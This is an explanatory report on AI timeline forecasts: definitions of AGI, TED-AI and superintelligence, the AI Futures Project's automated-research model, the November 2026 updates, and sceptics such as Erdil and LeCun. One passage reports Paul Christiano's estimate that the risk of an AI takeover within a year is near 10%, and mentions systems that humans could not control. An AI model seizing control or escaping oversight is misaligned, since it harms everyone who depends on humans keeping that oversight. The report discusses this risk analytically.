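# When superintelligence might arrive: expert estimates, and how sceptics of AI risk read "could come relatively soon"

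## What is being dated, and how a forecast is written down

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Estimates of its arrival range from next year to next century, or never. At the early end, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The median AI expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put a somewhat easier milestone at 2050, assuming it comes this century.

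Some of that gap comes from disagreement about AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisations, often reach very different dates. But a good part of the gap arises because forecasters date different things and use different rules to reduce a wide spread of possibilities to one year.

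### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Sources differ on how closely it must match them and on how much of the work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the phrase "most economically valuable work" in its founding charter, which leaves open what counts and how much is "most". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Sarma and colleagues summarise, measured AGI with a score based on psychological tests. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57%.

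The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts and practised forecasters, used a much tighter definition. The AI must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A footnote to the same publication is worded differently and requires the AI to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The panellists forecast the year in which more than half of them would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after AI meets either definition.

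In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from the valley and plan for it, but once they are in the haze they cannot say when they entered. Superintelligence is the clear air above. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether AI has entered the cloud, and cites a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that it had. On the loosest reading of the term, AGI has already arrived, so there is no future date to forecast.

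Large surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Read literally, "every task" includes wiring a house, so HLMI requires physical skills that most definitions of AGI leave out. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set a lower bar for HLMI, defining it as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

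The other milestones come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR need not know any law or medicine, so it could arrive before AGI in the demanding sense, and the usual ordering of these milestones by difficulty is only rough. Forecasters watch for it because AI that does AI research might build its own successors quickly.

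Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though an earlier definition required only that it be "at least as good". Superintelligence (ASI) must be much better than those experts. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the gap between an ASI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

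Usage is looser than these definitions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November forecasts, uses "superintelligence" for both a SAR and a TED-AI. That matters for the date because nobody knows how long the steps between them take. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, going from SAR to ASI sometimes takes months, and sometimes progress stalls until companies can add a lot more computing power.

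### Different targets, different years

A forecaster can give different dates for different milestones without contradicting himself. Around the start of 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave even odds of an Automated Coder, an AI that can take over all of an AI company's programming, by the middle of 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his even-odds date for TED-AI as January 2035. Anyone who quoted "Lifland's timeline" then could have been wrong by two and a half years if they used the date for the wrong milestone.

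The differences get larger between people. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition required intellect at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his even-odds date for the full automation of remote work. Anthropic and Erdil certainly disagree about AI, but the gap between their dates doesn't measure how much, because matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and replacing every remote worker are different achievements. Surveys have the same problem. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues polled gave 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the automation of all occupations, though the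 two seem nearly the same on their face.

Forecasts also differ in whether they date what an AI can do or its effects on the world. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its spread into ordinary products and from measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. It is doubtful how far that precedent applies to AI, because software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough AI might help with its own roll-out.

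People worried about AI often date other events. Mowshowitz lists the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome; a visible takeover by AI; and the death of everyone. The point of no return could come well before anything shows in economic statistics, so a forecaster who dates it will name an earlier year than an economist with the same view of the technology.

### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

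A timeline, properly stated, is a set of probabilities over years. Take an invented forecaster who has 100 percentage points to hand out over the dates when some milestone might arrive:

| Period | Chance it arrives in this period | Chance it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 15% | 30% |
| 2030 | 10% | 40% |
| 2031 | 6% | 46% |
| 2032 | 4% | 50% |
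| 2033–2040 | 16% (2% a year) | 66% |
| 2041–2060 | 14% | 80% |
| 2061–2100 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2100, or never | 10% | – |

The *mode* is the single most likely year, here 2029. The *median* is the date by which she gives a 50% chance of arrival, here the end of 2032. The median is also the 50th *percentile*, and other percentiles are defined the same way. Her 10th percentile, the date by which she gives a 10% chance, is in mid-2028, and her 90th is 2100. Her 80% interval runs between those two dates.

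Half of her probability falls within six years, and the other half trails off over the rest of the century and beyond. Most AI forecasts have this *long right tail*, because a milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but can be delayed almost without limit. The tail makes the median later than the mode. It also makes an ordinary average useless, because 2030 cannot be averaged with "never".

So she can say "2029 is the most likely year" and "it probably won't have happened by the end of 2029" without contradicting herself. A reporter who compared her mode from last year with her median from this year would conclude that she had pushed her forecast back by three years, even though it hadn't changed. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers did this in January 2026 when they compared the group's old most likely year with newer medians. The group's dates had moved later, but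 by less than the comparison suggested.

Real forecasts have much the same shape. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had his mode for TED-AI in 2028 with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030 and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord recast this in US presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. No single year sums that up. "Four years", as Ord says, would sound to almost everybody like "between three and five". Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder was more lopsided still, with a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 90th percentile in 2085. That is five years on one side of the median and more than fifty on the other. (Both men have since brought their dates forward.)

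Surveys must build such a spread from very few answers. Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent, for example the years by which they gave a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance, and fitted a smooth curve through them. They then averaged the curves. The "2047" for HLMI is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. It crosses 10% in 2027. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve choices. An averaged curve also mixes each researcher's own uncertainty with the disagreement between researchers.

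### The conditions attached

Many forecasts hold only if something else is true, and the condition tends to fall off when people repeat the number.

Forecasts commonly assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They call for such a slowdown in the same post, but they are forecasting what happens if companies carry on. The group's August forecasts, in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), likewise assumed development as fast as is technically feasible. Grace and colleagues set a broader condition for HLMI, asking respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

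How much this condition matters depends on how likely a slowdown is. Suppose the table above gives the invented forecaster's view if nobody intervenes, and she sees a one-in-three chance of a pause that delays arrival by ten years. Her chance of arrival by the end of 2032 then drops from 50% to about 33%, and her overall median moves from the end of 2032 to the middle of 2039, although her view of the technology hasn't changed. Because of the condition, the prediction of Lifland and colleagues would be neither right nor wrong if governments imposed a long pause in early 2027 and no SAR appeared.

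The other condition is that AGI arrives at all. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median lies between 2050 and 2065, or in the late 2050s by linear interpolation. This is rough, because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Still, 2050 is several years too early as a summary of when this panel thinks AGI is more likely than not to have arrived.

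The correction isn't always that big. The invented forecaster assigns 10% to "after 2100, or never". If she reported her median on the assumption that the milestone comes by 2100, it would fall in late 2031, only about a year before her unconditional median. Her cumulative probability rises faster around the median than the panel's does, so each percentage point shifts her date by less.

### Two kinds of sceptic

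An *AI risk sceptic* doubts that advanced AI poses a catastrophic risk, or that this risk should be a priority now. A *timeline sceptic* expects superintelligence to arrive late or never, whatever they think of its danger.

People often hold both doubts, but neither requires the other. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, far later than the AI Futures Project's current dates, yet he still wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes seriously the prospect of self-improving AI but denies that any milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. His doubt is about consequences, so it would apply even if the milestone came next year.

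## The case for superintelligence before 2030

People who expect superintelligence before 2030 mostly rely on the argument that AI is taking over AI research and will therefore speed up its own progress. Staff at AI companies improve models by writing code, choosing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. If AI does that work, each better model helps to build the next one sooner, and progress that might have taken human researchers decades could take a few years. On this view, AI only has to be close to doing AI research well today, which is a much narrower job than being close to superintelligence.

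### Signs that AI is taking over AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, makes the argument for general readers in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Some of his evidence comes from inside the companies. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top 10% of AI users each ran about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026, and over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, concluded in November that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

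The first two figures show how much the companies use AI, but a company can spend seven times as much on a tool without getting seven times as much out of it. METR's estimate is of progress, so the November 2026 forecasts rely heavily on it.

Patel also cites AI's progress in mathematics. He says that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2024 they could barely solve a high-school competition problem, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026, he says, an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. He expects AI to make similar progress in AI research.

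That step is open to dispute. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing group theory matters more to them than settling any one conjecture, whereas an AI company will use a recipe that trains a better model even if nobody understands it. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many already saw that attention, its main ingredient, was useful. If a lot of progress comes from persistently combining existing ideas, AI should be good at it.

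The comparison seems weaker when it comes to the computation needed to test an idea. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a company has to train a model to test a training recipe, and every experiment competes for the same chips. Anthropic also acknowledges in its essay *When AI builds itself* that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to use judgement in choosing goals, both in engineering and in research. It describes this as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. The date therefore depends a lot on how fast that gap closes, and the AI Futures Project has made the most detailed attempt to estimate this.

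### From automated coding to an intelligence explosion

The AI Futures Project built a model and runs it many times, each time with different values for the uncertain inputs. The spread of results gives the forecast. The same equations apply throughout, but the team divides the path to superintelligence into three stages because new factors start to matter at certain milestones.

**Coding.** The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The team originally estimated when it would arrive from METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. They extended the trend and guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need. They then slowed the trend to account for possible limits on chip production, investment or energy, and sped it up to account for AI help with research. Even without that help, the trend might have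 to curve upwards, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon.

Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, which is a serious problem for the method. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore adds company revenue and *uplift* (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) as measures.

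**Research taste.** An Automated Coder makes experiments quicker to set up, but somebody still has to pick the right ones. The team uses "research taste" for the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that matches the best human researcher at this skill. The stage will be short if AI already has good taste when it takes over coding, or if its taste improves quickly. Its length also depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, because a company with unlimited programmers can still run only as many experiments as its computers allow.

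**The intelligence explosion.** In the third stage, AI improves AI without needing human researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so each further gain needs more research effort. But each gain also improves the AI's research taste, so it learns more from each experiment. If the second effect is stronger, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last.

The timeline depends heavily on whether each doubling takes more or less time than the one before. In a made-up example where the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 27 months if each takes 80% as long as the one before, but about 13 years if each takes 20% longer. Nobody has measured which case applies, because the AI doesn't exist yet.

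The team was far from sure of a fast intelligence explosion. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and 60% within three years. The model, with his inputs, gave 26% and 43%. He went higher mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and with the wider economy. By these later odds, the scenario *AI 2027* is a fast case, because it goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, as Lifland recounts in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

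### Working an uplift forecast by hand

The uplift method is simple enough to do on paper. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus one. The team assumes this contribution doubles at a steady rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes a company's programmers three times as fast and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 17x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 2 to 16, which takes three doublings, or 15 months at five months each. The uplift itself rises from 3x to 5x, 9x and then 17x.

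If staff have overestimated the uplift and it is only 1.5x today, the quantity starts at 0.5 and needs five doublings, which take 25 months. If their estimate is right but each doubling takes ten months, the wait is 30 months. So an error in the growth rate can change the forecast more than a large error in the starting point.

Daniel Kokotajlo's real inputs in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x. The uplift in excess of 1x must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives an Automated Coder in May 2028. His full forecast was six months earlier, in November 2027, partly because the full model lets AI shorten the doubling time over time.

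Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time was a compromise. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because the latest model in the series was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. He treated 1.04x, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. METR thought that range was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04x, with everything else the same, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2030, only two years later, although AI's contribution today would be 25 times smaller.

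### Which inputs the team measured

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that some of its inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Time horizons and company revenue are measurements. Uplift is in between, because it mostly comes from asking people how much faster AI makes them. The 20x threshold is a judgement, as are the rate at which AI's research taste improves and how much a shortage of computing power slows research. Some early test results have informed the estimates of taste, however.

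In August the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the team found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured answers they already believed.

The authors used the same model and data but reached different dates, which also shows how much their forecasts depend on judgement. Kokotajlo's even-odds date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was in 2030, while Lifland's was in 2070.

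Lifland told AXRP that the year in *AI 2027* matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so companies mainly needed to train it on those. The year did not come from a model. The team made its numerical forecasts later, and they mostly served to explain its reasoning.

### The November 2026 update

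METR's report on Anthropic changed the minds of Lifland and colleagues. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was making progress twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74.) By that measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November.

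Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because faster staff still have to wait for the same computers.

The team then estimated when a SAR would arrive in several ways. The simplest assumes that AI progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, and finds when AI's research taste matches the best human's. A second extends staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work as a whole. A third extends an Anthropic graph of how many research tasks AI does at each level of automation.

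A fourth method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI into one score. Each extra point on the index seems to multiply research uplift by more than it used to, and the team assumes that this factor will keep growing linearly. The estimate depends on how much AI was already helping with research a year ago. If it was hardly helping, all the speed-up happened within twelve months, so the factor is growing faster.

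They also looked at a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson and reran their own full model, keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7x in November 2026.

| Method | Date for a SAR | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertain inputs | Leaves out further speed-up from automation, so may be too late |
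| Labour uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate their own speed-up |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
| Research uplift per ECI point | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI barely helped a year ago | Needs an uplift figure for a year ago |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can keep an explosion going |
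| AI Futures Model, filtered to fit November | February 2027 | Uses only simulations that looked very unlikely in August |

The filtered model gives the earliest date because it includes further automation and the simulations left after filtering usually start with better research taste. In the middle case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the team also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later.

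All but one of these methods give a median or best guess in 2027, but they aren't six separate pieces of evidence. The estimates draw on METR's report, on figures from Anthropic's own staff, or on both, and all of that is about one company. METR also gives a range for the overall acceleration. If the true figure were 1.3x, the same arithmetic would put AI's share at about 1.2x, no higher than the figure the team used for May, and much of the surprise would go away.

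The team's overall forecasts also draw on other evidence and the authors' judgement. All the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. This was a big change for Lifland, who three months earlier had given even odds of an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, by January 2030. The authors say METR's report was the biggest single reason for the update. They published quickly and warned that the modelling could contain errors.

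The TED-AI forecast also requires the step from a SAR to TED-AI to be short. An AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task also beats them at AI research, so TED-AI can't arrive before AI has a SAR's abilities. Someone who gave a 70% chance of a SAR in 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI by the end of that year would be giving about a 70% chance that, if a SAR arrives in 2027, AI masters all the other professions before the year ends. METR's report contains no evidence on that step, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*.

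Kokotajlo remains the most confident. In a late November conversation, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a more than 50% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. He expects superintelligence in 2027.

### Christiano, Patel and Mowshowitz

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which researches how to keep AI under human control. He led similar work at OpenAI and then ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In an interview Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Because this is a harder milestone than TED-AI and his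 year ends in mid-November 2027, his estimate may be closer to the AI Futures Project's 35–65% than it appears.

He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies race ahead without precautions. His estimate for superintelligence itself is higher, at about 30%, because he doesn't think superintelligence would always take over, or that companies will necessarily race ahead.

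Christiano's reasons overlap with the team's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to METR's finding and to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. He expects automation to increase the amount and quality of labour in AI research. His change of date carries some weight because he hasn't always argued for sudden change. The AI Futures Project lists his older essay *Takeoff speeds* among the arguments for a slow transition. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that Christiano's picture, apart from the timing, is remarkably close to one Christiano might have given in 2016.

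Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen as early as 2027. He calls this superintelligence, but under this report's definitions it is TED-AI. He thinks AI that matches the best humans at AI research is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

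Patel has not concluded that today's models can do most jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers a reader who complains that people who use AI at work every day see nothing like what he describes. He replies that he has himself spent a year and a half arguing that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that it is wrong to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI being unusually good at AI research, and on that research producing the abilities AI lacks elsewhere. A lawyer's experience that AI is unreliable is therefore consistent with his forecast, though she has reason to ask why progress in AI research would solve the problems she sees.

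Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of all these changes but does not go as far as the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now expect full superintelligence in 2027, which he considers only a possibility. Small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can change the date a lot, so he wants plans that also work if superintelligence does not arrive in 2027.

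Lifland and colleagues considered the METR report the biggest single piece of new evidence. But Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving. Whether that criticism is fair depends on how much one trusts what companies say about themselves.

### What the heads of the companies have said

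In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about spring 2030. Their predictions, including that of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, were about AGI, so it would be wrong to report them as promises of *superintelligence* by 2030.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has since sounded more excited, but his forecasts have not become more precise. In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control, and it has no agreed threshold, as Sanders (2026) explains in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Altman gave no date, whereas his older phrase "a few thousand days" gave a rough timescale. Days earlier,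 he had said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). That claim doesn't give a date for superintelligence either, and a chief executive would be expected to praise a coming product.

Anthropic has been much more specific. In March 2025 it forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, a prediction that came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A Redwood Research writer who doubted the date knew of no other AI company with an official timeline. The date is now only months away, and the forecast requires Nobel-level ability, which is a high bar. In early December 2026 Amodei published another essay, on what AI legislation should contain and what Anthropic has done on its own to pace development, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197*.

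These men have an obvious interest in predicting early dates. Their companies need money for ever larger computers, and investors will pay more if they think the next model could do most of the world's intellectual work. Patel, who himself expects an early date, says the companies use mathematical breakthroughs to "hype up future model releases". Outsiders should discount such statements, especially vague ones like Altman's, which no event could prove wrong.

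But the leaders also know things that outsiders don't. They see models before release and know how much of their own research AI is doing. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data for three months and reached an estimate that the AI Futures Project, using public data, had thought very unlikely. That suggests public data had lagged behind what insiders could see, at least at one company.

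Some of what the leaders say also goes against their interest in selling more AI quickly. In the same podcast, Altman said he wasn't very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if companies started full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human input. He wants limits on how fast and how far it can go. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee but was speaking as a private citizen, wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. A warning can also be advertising, since it implies that the product is powerful, but it is hard to see how asking for a pause helps to sell anything. Christiano thinks better security might take six to twelve months, and a pause that long would cost OpenAI a lot.

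## The case for superintelligence in the late 2030s or later

Most people who expect superintelligence in the late 2030s or later agree that AI is improving quickly. They disagree with those who expect it sooner, and with each other, about what is still missing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, thinks the leading companies are building the wrong kind of system. Ege Erdil mostly expects a long wait for computing power and for data from real work. The two arguments are independent and imply quite different delays.

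### Erdil's 2040

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to the conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo that Patel published in late November 2026. His April 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of 2045 for automating remote work and a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. He thought 2045 was aggressive by most people's standards, and mentioned that economists such as William Nordhaus still allowed for more than a century. His median has therefore moved about five years earlier in nineteen months, or further if "full automation" now includes manual work.

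Full automation and superintelligence are different milestones, but in 2025 Erdil didn't expect AI progress to speed up much until AI had already automated a lot of the economy. This suggests that he would date superintelligence to around 2040 or later.

Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about the *software-only singularity*, an intelligence explosion that runs on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. It might bring ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

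Erdil argued in 2025 that a researcher's job is much messier than writing code and reasoning about results, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. If he is right, there may never be a period in which AI can do AI research but can't do most other office jobs. In 2025 the best AI scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which 1 is the level of human experts. Epoch AI similarly argues that these problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas a real AI company has millions of lines of code and many projects running at once.

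He also expects experiments to slow research down. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and coding, and half waiting for experiments to run. An AI that did all the thinking and coding instantly would only double the speed of research. For research to go ten times as fast, the waiting could take up no more than a tenth of the original time. On these made-up numbers, the 1.7x speed-up that the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's report on Anthropic would already be close to the 2x ceiling. Someone who thinks there is no such ceiling can read the same 1.7x as the start of an explosion, so the measurement alone can't settle the argument.

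Erdil's other reason is that many of the best ideas in AI software seem to work only on very large computers. Companies need those computers both to discover the ideas and to benefit from them, so software progress might slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

He described these arguments as "not very strong". He thought a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if they all failed. His position is mostly that nobody has good enough evidence to expect one, and he still held that view three weeks after METR published its report.

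Those who expect superintelligence sooner think better research taste will get more out of each experiment. Kokotajlo also thinks that once AI has taken over AI research, weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do "will melt away relatively quickly". He is relying on faster research to remove the obstacles that Erdil thinks will prevent research from speeding up.

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text) than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. Both tasks require expertise only in machine learning, so AI could plausibly take them over. This weakens the claim that AI companies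 must wait for fresh data from the world, at least for pre-training. It provides little evidence about how AI might learn to manage a factory, where the useful data may not exist in any body of text.

### The revenue forecast

Erdil's original date of 2045 also came from a revenue forecast. To track how useful AI is, he used the revenue of NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips. He then estimated the revenue that would correspond to automating all remote work. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so a naive worldwide figure is $30 trillion, which he cut to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

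NVIDIA's revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if it kept growing by the same percentage, but would take centuries if it kept growing by the same number of dollars, as it had since early 2023. Erdil expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

That modest slowdown has a large effect. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. With steady growth, all seven doublings take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, the seventh alone takes eight and a half years, and all seven take 26. He cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

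So far the slowdown hasn't shown up in AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, or about 4.8 times. If that rate continued, the three would reach Erdil's $20 trillion in early 2030. It shouldn't be expected to continue that long, and internet companies grew very fast for ten years before their growth collapsed. But the 2025 figures are evidence against the view that growth was already levelling off, so moving his median earlier seems reasonable.

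### What Erdil expects in 2027

Erdil made two testable predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and AI that can control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

These are bold predictions for someone with a 2040 median, but they won't do much to decide between him and Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027 and presumably expects it to be able to play a video game. If AI fails at both tasks, both men will have been too optimistic. If it succeeds, that will count mainly against people who think current methods can't cope with unfamiliar or physical situations. The amount of practice AI needs will matter too. Patel regards the speed at which an AI masters a game it has never seen as a good measure of general intelligence, because people learn new games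 so much faster than AI does. An AI that beats every game after a million attempts at each would fulfil Erdil's prediction but still learn far more slowly than people.

### Whether language models lack something essential

LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and has since founded AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. These models learn by predicting the next word in a text. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that this works well for coding and mathematics because the sequences are predictable, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026). Most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. For example, a video of a busy street has far more plausible continuations than a line of a proof.

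LeCun's evidence is that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do new tasks without training. He wants to build *world models*, systems that learn physical laws and causes and predict the results of their own actions.

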